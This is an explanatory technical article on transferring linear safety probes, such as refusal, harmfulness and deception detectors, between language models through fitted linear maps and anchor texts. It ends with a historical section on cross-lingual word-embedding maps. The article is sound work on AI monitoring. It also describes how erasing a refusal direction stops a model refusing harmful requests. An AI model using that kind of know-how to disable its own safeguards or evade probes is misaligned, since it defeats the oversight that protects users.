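# When a safety probe trained on one language model can be carried to another

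## What a safety probe is and why it does not fit a second model

A safety probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text. It returns a score that warns of, for example, a harmful request or a deceptive answer. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to train a probe, and running it adds almost no computation. Some developers already use probes against misuse in public products. But a probe's weights are fitted to the internal numbers of one model. A new model represents the same text with different numbers, so the probe's owner has to train another or find a way to translate the first. Whether translation works depends on how similar the two separately trained models are internally and on what the probe detects.

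### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how this list is computed. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model has learned for that token. Each layer then adds two contributions: one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. An activation is this list at one layer and one token. Its length is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. One can picture an activation in that model as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction as an arrow in that space.

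Many concepts seem to lie along such arrows. For example, activations on harmful requests seem to sit further along some direction than activations on harmless ones. A linear probe uses such a direction, *w*, and a threshold. It scores an activation *x* by multiplying *w* and *x* entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives the dot product *w · x*. It flags the activation if the score exceeds the threshold. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that the score depends only on the component of *x* along *w*, so an activation can move any distance at right angles to *w* without changing its score.

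There are two common ways to find *w*. The simpler one, the mean-difference probe, subtracts the average activation over the negative examples from the average over the positive ones, *w* = μ₁ − μ₀. It has nothing to tune, and it ignores how widely the examples scatter around their averages. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels, usually with a penalty on large weights, and it does account for scatter. If the examples of both classes vary widely along some axis, that axis is a poor guide to the label even when the two averages differ along it, so logistic regression gives it less weight. In the textbook case, the two classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ (the table of how the coordinates vary together). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains that the ideal direction is then Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),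 and that no other score separates the clouds better. Logistic regression estimates this same direction.

### Scoring a probe, and scoring a carried one

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives four harmful prompts the scores 9, 8, 6 and 4, and five harmless prompts the scores 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The probe ranks nineteen of the twenty harmful–harmless pairs correctly, missing only the 4 against the 5, so its AUROC is 19/20, or 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but someone still has to choose a threshold before even a good probe can be used to flag prompts.

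Now call a probe *native* if its owner trained it with labels on the model where it runs, and *carried* if it comes from another model and has seen no labels from the new one. Say the probe above is native, and a carried probe ranks only sixteen of the same twenty pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.80. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 gives 84%, which flatters the carried probe, since a coin toss would get 53% by the same sum. Sadeghi and Becker therefore subtract the 0.5 first:

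retention = (0.80 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 67%

A retention of 1 means the carried probe does as well as the native one, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Retention depends on which native probe is used in the denominator, and papers differ on this. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) carried mean-difference probes for whether a statement is true between six models and reached an AUROC of 0.82. That is 86% retention against native mean-difference probes and 74% against native logistic probes, which performed better.

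### Two running examples

The refusal direction comes from Arditi and colleagues. They ran 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones through a chat model, then subtracted the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful one at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's instruction and the model's reply. They tested the resulting vectors on separate prompts and kept the one that was best at switching refusal off and on. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same method with 450 prompts of each kind.

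The name "refusal direction" is slightly misleading. The direction is named for its effect when someone adds or removes it. As a probe, it detects something close to harmfulness, because the prompts contrast harmful requests with harmless ones, not refused requests with answered ones.

For deception, the contrast is between instructions to be honest and instructions to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on this contrast in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in detail in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. One prompt begins "Pretend you are an honest person", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researchers follow both prompts with the same factual statement, written as if the model had said it. Logistic regression then learns to predict from the model's activations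 on the statement which prompt came before it. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot learn instead whether the completed sentence is true.

The statement is identical in both conditions, so whatever the probe picks up must come from the instruction. This is why the instruction's wording matters most. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token choices, and the choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The term "deception probe" therefore covers a family of probes, each of which detects some kinds of deception well and others poorly.

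### Why the coordinates do not match

The most obvious obstacle is that the two models' activations can differ in width. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers and those in Gemma-4-12B have 3,840, so the dot product of a Llama probe's 4,096 weights with a Gemma activation is undefined.

Equal width does not help much, because the tenth coordinate of one model need not represent the same thing as the tenth coordinate of another. In a model with only two dimensions, for example, a harmful prompt might give the activation (3, 1) and a harmless one (0, 1). The probe *w* = (1, 0) scores them 3 and 0. Rotating the whole space 90 degrees counterclockwise changes the activations to (−1, 3) and (−1, 0), and the old probe scores both at −1. The activations are as far apart as before, but they now differ along the second axis, so the probe would have to rotate with them, to (0, 1).

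We can rotate a transformer's activations in this way without changing its outputs. To do so, we rotate everything that the layers write into the residual stream and adjust every weight matrix that reads from it to match, with some care over the normalisation steps. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves a related result. If two models with final layers of the same width give identical outputs on every input, then under standard technical conditions their final-layer activations differ by an invertible affine map, which is some combination of rotation, stretching, shearing and a shift. The models' behaviour therefore determines these activations only up to such a map. A probe in one model has an exact counterpart in the other, with the same score on every input, but we can't write it down without knowing the map. Real models never agree perfectly, and the theorem covers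 only the last layer. The paper also proves a weaker version for models whose outputs nearly agree.

It is easy to test how badly an untranslated probe does on a second model if both models have the same shape. Bakker and Louizos (2026) did this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies but both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They trained probes at layer 25 of one model and applied them unchanged at layer 25 of the other. Some probes predicted which option the model was about to choose in a multiple-choice quiz, and others predicted which option was correct. Across six versions of the quizzes and both directions of transfer, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.480, compared with 0.966 for native probes. Transferred probes for unsafe replies averaged 0.497.

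Individual quiz results varied widely around the average, from 0.196 to 0.695, with large error bars. A score of 0.196 is worse than guessing and means that the probe ranked most pairs backwards. This is roughly what one should expect from an arbitrary direction in the new space, which may point partly towards the property or away from it by accident. Without labels in the new model, one can't tell which. The second model did contain the information. When Bakker and Louizos described each activation by its angles to a shared set of example texts instead of by its raw coordinates, the average for the quizzes rose to 0.940 on the same two models.

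In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) examined the mismatch between models that differ only in their random starting point. The study used two small models, each trained several times. One was a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters that checks brackets. The other was Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters and a width of 512, of which there were nine separately trained copies. McCann trained a feature dictionary (a sparse autoencoder, which learns a set of directions for rebuilding activations) on one copy and applied it to the other copies. In most layers, the rebuilt activations were less accurate than guessing the average every time. McCann then used one batch of activations to fit a single rotation between the two copies. With this rotation, the same dictionary recovered 85 to 99% of the variance in Pythia.

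The fitted rotation *R* was nowhere near "no rotation". A standard measure of its distance from the identity matrix *I* obeys

‖*R* − *I*‖² = 2*d* − 2 tr(*R*)

where *d* is the width and tr(*R*), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a rotation drawn at random the trace is close to zero, so the distance should come out near √(2*d*), which is 32.00 for a width of 512. McCann measured 31.99. That number alone is weak evidence, since plenty of orderly matrices also have a trace of zero; merely reshuffling the coordinates so that none keeps its place would do it. McCann therefore also compared the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations with those of random ones and could not tell them apart, and found *R* no closer to a reshuffling than chance would put it.

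The finding that sibling models need a large rotation before a tool from one works on the other looks solid at this scale, but the claim that the rotation is *uniformly* random is less certain. McCann's shorter account, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists that claim among the points most in need of scrutiny and notes that nobody has run the test on models above ten billion parameters. There is also older evidence that the coordinates are not perfectly interchangeable. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that, contrary to theory, some individual axes carry special significance in trained transformers. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately. Rotation also does not account for every difference between the Pythia copies, since individual features still fired in only loosely similar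 patterns after the correction. There is no reason to expect models from different companies, with different data and widths, to be more alike than siblings.

### Who would want to carry a probe

Models change often, and each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months. Building a native probe for a new model means collecting labelled prompts again, extracting activations, choosing a layer, and fitting and validating the probe. Most of this is quick if the labelled prompts are still available, and Alpman and Altun, whose paper is about carrying probes, say that retraining is then "inexpensive and usually preferable". They see a use for carried probes when the training texts are gone, when privacy rules keep the texts from leaving the place that holds them, or when the texts belong to an outside vendor and the new model has to be deployed immediately.

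Even then, carrying a probe can save little labelling. Alpman and Altun found that a native probe needed at most four labelled examples to match a carried one at spotting unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test set whose safe prompts contain alarming words. It needed 21 for judging whether statements are true and 57 for a task built on mathematics problems. Someone who can label sixty examples in an afternoon should probably do that and train a native probe. Carrying makes more sense when labels take a lot of work, for example when each one requires running the new model through a long scenario and having an expert judge what it did. But such a label describes how one model behaved, and the new model may behave differently on the same text.

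### Detecting, steering and meaning the same thing

Suppose someone has fitted a map between two models and used it to carry a direction from the first to the second. The direction still *detects* the property if its scores rank examples with the property above examples without it in the second model. Retention measures this, given some labelled test data for the second model.

A probe's direction can also be used for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs in order to change what the model does. Arditi and colleagues induced refusal this way. A direction that detects a concept well may not steer well, even within a single model. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions, from the scatter-corrected discriminant to the plain mean difference, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept,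 the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for detection were. A refusal direction carried to a new model might therefore detect harmful requests well but have little effect on refusal.

The direction may also not mean the same thing in both models, or may never have meant what the probe's owner thought. XSTest pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with questions about killing a person, so that vocabulary alone does not show which are harmful. Tsatsos trained harmfulness probes on it, and they beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second collection of prompts, the margin shrank to as little as 0.03 for one model, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but were not. They had partly learned to detect alarming wording. If such a probe is carried to another model without any loss,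 its retention will be close to 1, but it will raise the same false alarms there.

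## Fitting a linear map and moving a probe through it

Carrying a probe from model A to model B requires knowing which activations in B correspond to which activations in A. Nobody can work this out from the weights, but it is easy to make matched examples by running both models on the same text. A few hundred unlabelled texts are enough to fit a linear map between the two models' activation spaces.

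### From anchor texts to matched activations

Texts used this way are called anchors, and they need not be related to what the probe detects. Alpman and Altun use 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built from Wikipedia. Sadeghi and Becker use 12,800 texts, which are 6,400 Wikipedia sentences each run once in full and once cut off halfway. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses 180,000 samples of web text.

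Models from different families split a text into tokens at different places, so a token in one model may have no counterpart in the other. Sadeghi and Becker, like Alpman and Altun, therefore use only the activation at the last token, the only one computed from the whole text, and get one matched pair from each anchor. Chen and colleagues worked with models from the same family that share a tokeniser, so they could match activations token by token.

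The next step is to centre the activations by subtracting each model's average over the anchors. Activations tend to cluster far from the origin, and a rotation about the origin cannot also shift one cluster onto the other. After centring, both clusters are centred at zero, and the map only has to account for how each text differs from the average. Models also differ greatly in scale. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker use, a typical activation has a length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A difference in scale alone does not affect how a probe ranks texts, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

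### Which layer goes with which

Fitting a map also requires choosing a layer in each model. Researchers commonly match layers by relative depth, assuming that models with different numbers of layers do similar work at similar fractions of their depth. Alpman and Altun use layer round(0.6 × *L*) − 1, counting from zero, where *L* is the number of layers. This is layer 18 in a 32-layer model and layer 28 in a 48-layer model. Sadeghi and Becker use a layer at about 0.44 of the depth, which is layer 14 of 32 and layer 21 of 48.

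The choice of layer hardly matters for a native probe. Sadeghi and Becker tried ten depths, and in every model their chosen layer was within 0.004 AUROC of the best one, averaged over three concepts. A carried probe can be much more sensitive to the layer. When Alpman and Altun moved from 0.5 to 0.6 of the model's depth, native mean-difference probes for whether a statement is true improved from 0.81 to 0.87, while the carried ones improved from 0.67 to 0.82. Probes for harmful requests did almost equally well at both depths. So, at least for some properties, a layer that looks acceptable in each model separately may still be a poor one for fitting the map between them.

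Layers can also be paired by comparing their activations. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in the smaller model and compare it with every layer of the larger one using singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which measures how strongly the main directions in two sets of activations correlate. They then choose the layer with the highest score. This paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, which has 24. Matching by relative depth would have given layer 12.

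Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tried depths from one eighth to seven eighths of the way through each model and kept the one where directions for the same behaviour agreed best across model families. This choice required a labelled direction from every model, apparently including the one they later treat as unseen, so their procedure is probably not quite as label-free as they present it.

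All of these methods make the simplifying assumption that each layer corresponds to a single layer in the other model. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Their method, MATCHA, maps the new model's activations into the activation space of the model the probe was trained on. For each layer of the probe's original model, it computes a weighted mixture of all the new model's layers, with weights that can change from prompt to prompt. A projection shared by all layers, followed by a small nonlinear network, then converts the mixture into the original model's coordinates.

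They trained this on about a thousand conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The learned weights matched layers roughly in order of depth, but each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the other model. The retrieval measures, which check whether a mapped activation has the right nearest neighbours, all got worse when only a single source layer was allowed. Between models of similar size, one of these measures rose from 0.73 with relative-depth pairing to 0.83 with learned weights, though another rose only from 0.447 to 0.455. One would expect a band because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold similar activations. The band also suggests that pairing a layer with one a layer or so away from its best partner should usually do little harm.

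### Two ways to fit the map

Let *x* be the activation of a text in A and *y* the activation of the same text in B. The rows of the matrix *X* are the centred anchor activations from A, and the rows of *Y* are those from B.

The *ridge map* looks for a matrix *F* and an offset *f* such that *y* ≈ *Fx* + *f*. It minimises the squared error over the anchors plus a penalty on large entries:

Σ ‖*y* − *Fx* − *f*‖² + α‖*F*‖²

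The solution is

*F* = *Y*ᵀ*X*(*X*ᵀ*X* + α*I*)⁻¹,  *f* = ȳ − *F*x̄

where x̄ and ȳ are the anchor averages and ᵀ denotes the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. The penalty is essential with few anchors. A map from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-4-12B has 4,096 × 3,840 entries, or 15.7 million, while 600 anchors supply only 2.3 million numbers to fit. Without a penalty, infinitely many matrices would reproduce the anchors perfectly, and most of them would be useless on any other text. The usual way to set α is to test several values on anchors left out of the fit.

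The resulting map is far from exact. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, it explained 48 to 70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts they used for truthfulness and sentiment.

The *Procrustes map* allows only rotations and reflections. In other words, its matrix *Q* must satisfy *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*, so that it preserves all lengths and angles. For centred activations of equal width, the squared error is

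Σ ‖*y* − *Qx*‖² = Σ ‖*y*‖² + Σ ‖*x*‖² − 2 Σ *y* · *Qx*

The first two sums do not depend on *Q*, so the best *Q* is the one that makes Σ *y* · *Qx* as large as possible. Everything relevant to that sum is in the matrix *C* = *Y*ᵀ*X*, which records how each coordinate of B varies together with each coordinate of A. Its singular value decomposition, *C* = *USV*ᵀ, breaks it into pairs of directions. Each pair has a direction *v*ᵢ in A, a direction *u*ᵢ in B, and a number *s*ᵢ for how strongly the two vary together. The *v*ᵢ are perpendicular to each other and so are the *u*ᵢ. In these terms,

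Σ *y* · *Qx* = Σ *s*ᵢ (*u*ᵢ · *Qv*ᵢ)

Both *u*ᵢ and *Qv*ᵢ have length 1, so their dot product is at most 1. It reaches 1 for every pair at once if *Q* sends each *v*ᵢ to its *u*ᵢ, and the matrix that does this is

*Q* = *UV*ᵀ

The Procrustes map therefore uses the decomposition to find out which directions belong together and then ignores how strongly they do.

The same formula works when the widths differ. If B is wider than A, *Q* places the whole of A's space inside B's without distorting it. If B is narrower, some of A has to go. A map from Llama's 4,096 dimensions to Gemma's 3,840 discards at least 256 of them. (In that case ‖*Qx*‖ also depends on *Q*, so *UV*ᵀ still maximises the alignment between the two models but no longer gives exactly the smallest squared error.)

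The number of anchors sets a tighter limit. Centred activations add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others, and *n* anchors span at most *n* − 1 dimensions. With 600 anchors, the map connects at most 599 dimensions of A to 599 of B and sends everything else to zero, including any part of the probe outside those 599. The ridge map has the same limit. Alpman and Altun estimate that, with 600 anchors, this lowers the best possible cosine between a carried mean-difference probe and the native one by 10.5% for harmful requests and by 30.4% for telling hard mathematics problems from easy ones. But having so few anchors also makes the fit quick to compute, because one can first describe each model's anchors in a basis for the space they span, and then decompose a 600 × 600 matrix instead of the full *C*.

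### How a probe moves, and how a steering direction moves

Once we have a map from A to B, it's tempting to push the probe's direction through it and use whatever comes out. For steering that is correct. Suppose somebody adds a vector δ to an activation in A. The corresponding activation in B changes by

*F*(*x* + δ) + *f* − (*Fx* + *f*) = *F*δ

The offset cancels, so the steering direction for B is *F*δ.

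A probe is a different kind of object. It is a set of weights for turning an activation into a score. When B processes a prompt, we have *y* and want the score that the old probe would have given to *x*. We therefore need a map in the opposite direction, *x* ≈ *Gy* + *g*. Substituting this into the old score gives

*w* · *x* ≈ *w* · (*Gy* + *g*) = (*G*ᵀ*w*) · *y* + *w* · *g*

So the probe for B is *G*ᵀ*w*, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the old probe. The last term is a constant, so it does not affect the AUROC, but a threshold *t* in A becomes *t* − *w* · *g* in B.

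A change of units shows why steering directions and probes convert differently. If A records weight in kilograms and B records it in grams, a steering direction converts like an increase in weight, so 2 in A becomes 2,000 in B. A probe converts like a price per unit of weight, so 5 in A becomes 0.005 in B.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose B's activations are A's with the first coordinate doubled and the second halved, so *F* = diag(2, 0.5) and *G* = diag(0.5, 2). If the probe in A is (1, 1), the rule just derived gives (0.5, 2) as the probe in B, while applying *F* to the probe gives (2, 0.5).

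| Activation in A | Score in A with (1, 1) | Activation in B | Score in B with (0.5, 2) | Score in B with (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | (2, 1) | 3 | 4.5 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | (4, 0.25) | 2.5 | 8.125 |

The correct probe reproduces both scores, but the forward-mapped one reverses their order because it puts extra weight on the coordinate that B has already stretched. However, (2, 0.5) is the correct steering direction, because adding (1, 1) to an activation in A corresponds to adding (2, 0.5) in B.

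For a rotation, the two rules agree. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so the reverse map is *G* = *Q*ᵀ and *G*ᵀ*w* = *Qw*, which the steering rule also gives. In the previous section's example of a 90-degree rotation, both rules turn the probe (1, 0) into (0, 1), as required. When the widths are unequal, *Q* has no inverse, but the rules still agree if *Q*ᵀ is used as the reverse map.

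Chen and colleagues stated both rules in 2025. They trained the two maps together, with a penalty that pushed each to be the inverse of the other, though a perfect inverse is impossible when the models' widths differ. To check how much a round trip loses, they mapped a model's activation to the other model and back, then let the first model continue from the result. Going from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B and back raised the smaller model's prediction loss only from 2.52 to 2.53, while the opposite round trip raised the larger model's from 2.36 to 2.66. The larger model's loss rose more because its activations have to pass through a narrower space, which can't hold all their information.

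Sadeghi and Becker fit *F* and *G* separately, each by ridge regression, and tested what happens when a probe is carried with the wrong rule, forward-mapping. Forward-mapped probes carried into Gemma-3-12B had a retention between −0.10 and 0.17, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for the same probes carried correctly. With Llama and Qwen as targets, the wrong rule still gave 0.62 to 0.87, against 0.81 to 0.91 for the right one, so someone who tested only on those two models could easily have missed the mistake.

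A mean-difference probe can be moved in two ways, because μ₁ − μ₀ is both a set of weights and the displacement from one class average to the other. Moving it by *G*ᵀ reproduces the scores it gave in A. Moving it forward by *F* approximates the difference between the class averages in B, which is B's native mean-difference probe. Both are reasonable, but they give different probes unless the map is a rotation. The difference matters in Gemma, where the native mean-difference probe for truthfulness has an AUROC of only 0.60 at the layer that Sadeghi and Becker use, because most of that vector's length lies along directions that have little to do with truth. Forward-mapped probes probably fail in Gemma for a similar reason.

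There is another way to look at the ridge version of the probe rule. Writing out *G*ᵀ*w* with the ridge formula gives

*G*ᵀ*w* = (*Y*ᵀ*Y* + α*I*)⁻¹*Y*ᵀ(*Xw*)

Here *Xw* is just the list of scores that the old probe gives to the anchors in A. The formula is what one would get by training a new linear probe in B to imitate those scores. Alpman and Altun also tested this directly, choosing the penalty for each probe separately. It does without a full map between the spaces, but it has to be repeated for every probe, whereas one Procrustes map serves them all. (Which map carries probes best is a question for later, and fitting the anchors more closely turns out not to settle it.)

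### Shared anchors instead of a fitted map

Moschella and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that does not fit a map at all. It describes each activation by how similar it is to the activations of a fixed set of anchors. With anchor activations *a*₁ to *a*ₖ from the same layer of the same model, the relative representation of *x* is

*r*(*x*) = [*s*(*x*, *a*₁), *s*(*x*, *a*₂), …, *s*(*x*, *a*ₖ)]

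where *s* is a measure of similarity such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Every model now produces *k* numbers, whatever its width, and the tenth number always refers to the tenth anchor. A probe trained on these numbers in A can be applied to the same *k* numbers in B.

This works perfectly if B is a rotated copy of A, since rotation leaves every angle unchanged. It is less accurate for the stretched space in the worked example, where the angle between the two activations is about 49 degrees in A and 23 degrees in B. Relative representations therefore assume, like the Procrustes map, that the two spaces have nearly the same shape. They avoid the fitting step, but they cannot correct for a difference in shape.

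Bakker and Louizos extend the method to all layers. They join the activations from every layer into one long vector, which for Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries, and measure the angle between a prompt's long vector *u* and an anchor's long vector *v*:

*s*(*u*, *v*) = arccos(*u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖))

Joining the activations from all layers into one long vector removes the need to choose a layer. The dot product of two such vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so layers whose activations have large norms dominate it. When Alpman and Altun rescaled every layer to the same norm, the median AUROC of the transferred probes rose from 0.712 to 0.735, which suggests that the unequal weighting hurts transfer somewhat. Bakker and Louizos use 300 anchors for quizzes and mathematics and 600 for unsafe replies. They draw these from the probe's own training data rather than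 from neutral text, so their method, as tested, uses some unlabelled text from the probe's domain.

The main practical drawback is that the probe has to be trained on anchor similarities from the start. If only an ordinary probe on A's raw activations is available, it has no weights to apply to the *k* similarities in B.

Kim and Han get round this by converting directions into anchor coordinates and back. They use 300 anchors, 20 from each of 15 language benchmarks. In each model they centre the anchor activations and scale them to length 1. Call the resulting matrices *X̂* in A and *Ŷ* in B, with one anchor per row. A direction *w* of length 1 in A becomes *X̂w*, a list of 300 cosines. They make such a list for each of several source models and average them into a single list, *c*. In the new model, they turn *c* back into an ordinary direction:

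*v* = *Ŷ*ᵀ*c*

Kim and Han point out that back-projection does not exactly invert the first step. With a single source model, the two steps together amount to *v* = *Ŷ*ᵀ*X̂w*. The matrix *Ŷ*ᵀ*X̂* is the Procrustes method's *C*, computed from anchors of length 1. Procrustes would decompose this matrix and discard the singular values, but back-projection keeps them. It therefore lengthens directions along which the anchors vary strongly in both models and shrinks the rest. Kim and Han thus get a linear map without fitting one, and it distorts the space more than a rotation would.

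They use *v* for steering. For detection, they can score a prompt by the dot product of *c* with the prompt's own 300 cosines. This equals *v* · (*y* − ȳ) / ‖*y* − ȳ‖, so the same vector can be used for both steering and detection, as with a rotation.

### What it takes to run a carried probe

None of these methods needs labels from the new model, except for Kim and Han's choice of layers. They all need at least one pass over the anchors in the new model and access to its activations, which rules out models available only through a text interface. They differ in what must be kept from the old model and in how much work each new prompt takes.

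| Method | Needed from the old model | Work for each prompt in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge or Procrustes map | A linear probe, and activations on the same anchors | One dot product at one layer |
| MATCHA (Sudakov and colleagues) | A probe, and activations on the training texts at all layers | A small network applied to all layers, then the probe |
| Relative representation, one layer | A probe trained on anchor similarities | A similarity to every anchor at one layer |
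| Relative representation, all layers (Bakker and Louizos) | A probe trained on anchor similarities | An angle to every anchor, using all layers |
| Back-projection (Kim and Han) | One or more directions, and activations on the same anchors | One dot product at one layer, divided by the activation's length after centring |

A map can be fitted without the old model if someone has saved its activations on the anchors. Each pair of models needs a separate fit, and carrying probes in every direction among six models takes 30 maps. With relative representations, each model only has to process the anchors once.

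Linear maps take the least time and memory to run, because the map can be folded into the probe beforehand. Instead of mapping each *y* back into A's space and then applying *w*, one computes *G*ᵀ*w* once, adjusts the threshold by the constant *w* · *g*, and discards the map. For a model with a width of 4,096, the folded probe is 4,096 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. Alpman and Altun measured less than 0.004 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. The all-layer relative representation took about 7 milliseconds in their tests and had to keep 148 megabytes of anchor activations in memory. The folded probe has the same form as a native one, so a system that already runs native probes can run it without modification.

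## Mapping word embeddings between languages and where it broke

Machine translation researchers were fitting linear maps between separately trained vector spaces years before anyone tried to carry a probe between models. From 2013 they used these maps to translate single words, and checked the translations against a dictionary to measure their accuracy. The maps worked surprisingly well at first. From 2018 several papers documented cases where they failed, sometimes completely, and researchers disagreed about why.

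### Translating a word by its position

A word embedding is a vector that represents one word. Unlike an activation, it is the same wherever the word occurs. The skip-gram method, for example, adjusts the vectors until each word's vector predicts nearby words well. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "lake" and "river", end up with vectors that are close together. A typical embedding has 300 numbers, and training requires only plain text in one language.

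Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, noticed that the English vectors for "one" to "five" formed nearly the same pattern as the Spanish vectors for *uno* to *cinco*, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. If whole vocabularies match like this, a linear map fitted on some known translations should also work for other words. They translated the 5,000 most frequent English words with Google Translate and fitted a matrix *W* to these pairs by least squares. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by *W* and picked the Spanish word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result.

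Researchers call this task bilingual lexicon induction. They usually score it by precision at 1, the share of test words whose nearest neighbour is a correct translation. Precision at 5 is the share with a correct translation among their five nearest neighbours.

On the next 1,000 most frequent words, the English–Spanish map's first choice was correct for 33% of words, and the correct translation was among its top five for 51%. Picking the Spanish word with the most similar spelling was correct for 13%. With embeddings trained on billions of words of news, the map's top-one and top-five accuracy reached 53% and 75%. Many of its wrong answers were close in meaning to the right ones. For *imperio*, which the dictionary translates as "empire", the map's top three were "dictatorship", "imperialism" and "tyranny". English to Vietnamese was much harder, with top-one and top-five accuracy of 10%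 and 30%, partly because the Vietnamese vocabulary contained many synonyms and only an exact match counted.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, pointed out that this procedure measures closeness in three different ways. Skip-gram training compares vectors by their dot product, fitting *W* minimises squared distance, and the final search uses the cosine. The length of a vector matters for the first two and is irrelevant to the search. Their remedy was to rescale every word vector to length 1 during training and to allow only orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections), which keep it at length 1. For two such vectors,

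‖*a* − *b*‖² = 2 − 2 *a* · *b*

and *a* · *b* is also their cosine, so all three measures agree.

With 300-dimensional embeddings, this raised English–Spanish precision at 1 from 30.4% to 39.0%. With 700 dimensions, precision rose from 20.7% to 41.0%. Overfitting is a likely reason for the larger gain at 700 dimensions, since the unconstrained map has 490,000 entries there and 90,000 at 300, and Xing and colleagues fitted both from the same 5,400 word pairs. But they changed the vector lengths and the type of map together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

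### Doing without the dictionary

*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) learned the map without any known translations. First, a small network, the discriminator, learns to tell mapped source vectors from real target vectors, while the training procedure adjusts the map to make them harder to tell apart. Once the two sets of vectors roughly overlap, the method builds a dictionary from frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours and fits a Procrustes map to those pairs.

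They also improved the search. In spaces with many dimensions, a few vectors called hubs are the nearest neighbours of a great many others, so a plain search returns them far too often. Conneau and colleagues corrected for this with a score named CSLS (cross-domain similarity local scaling):

CSLS(*Wx*, *y*) = 2 cos(*Wx*, *y*) − *r*(*Wx*) − *r*(*y*)

Here *r* is a vector's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high *r*, so CSLS selects it as a translation only if its cosine with the source word is unusually high. CSLS raised precision at 1 from 77.4% to 81.4% for an English–Spanish Procrustes map fitted on a dictionary.

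| Precision at 1, using CSLS | Procrustes map from 5,000 dictionary words | Map learned without a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| English to German | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| English to Russian | 51.7% | 44.0% |
| English to Chinese | 42.7% | 32.5% |

The rise from about 40% in 2015 to over 80% here comes partly from the text used to train the embeddings, which for Conneau and colleagues was Wikipedia. For English to Italian, the same Procrustes method scored 44.9% with embeddings from an older web crawl and 63.7% with Wikipedia embeddings. A newer embedding algorithm explained only about two points of the difference. They attributed the rest to words appearing together in similar patterns across the Wikipedias of different languages.

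### The near-isomorphism assumption

Without a dictionary, only the shapes of the two embedding clouds can guide the map. The method therefore assumes that the spaces are near-isomorphic, meaning that their points have almost the same distances and neighbours. A Procrustes map fitted on a dictionary assumes this too, but it starts from correct word pairs.

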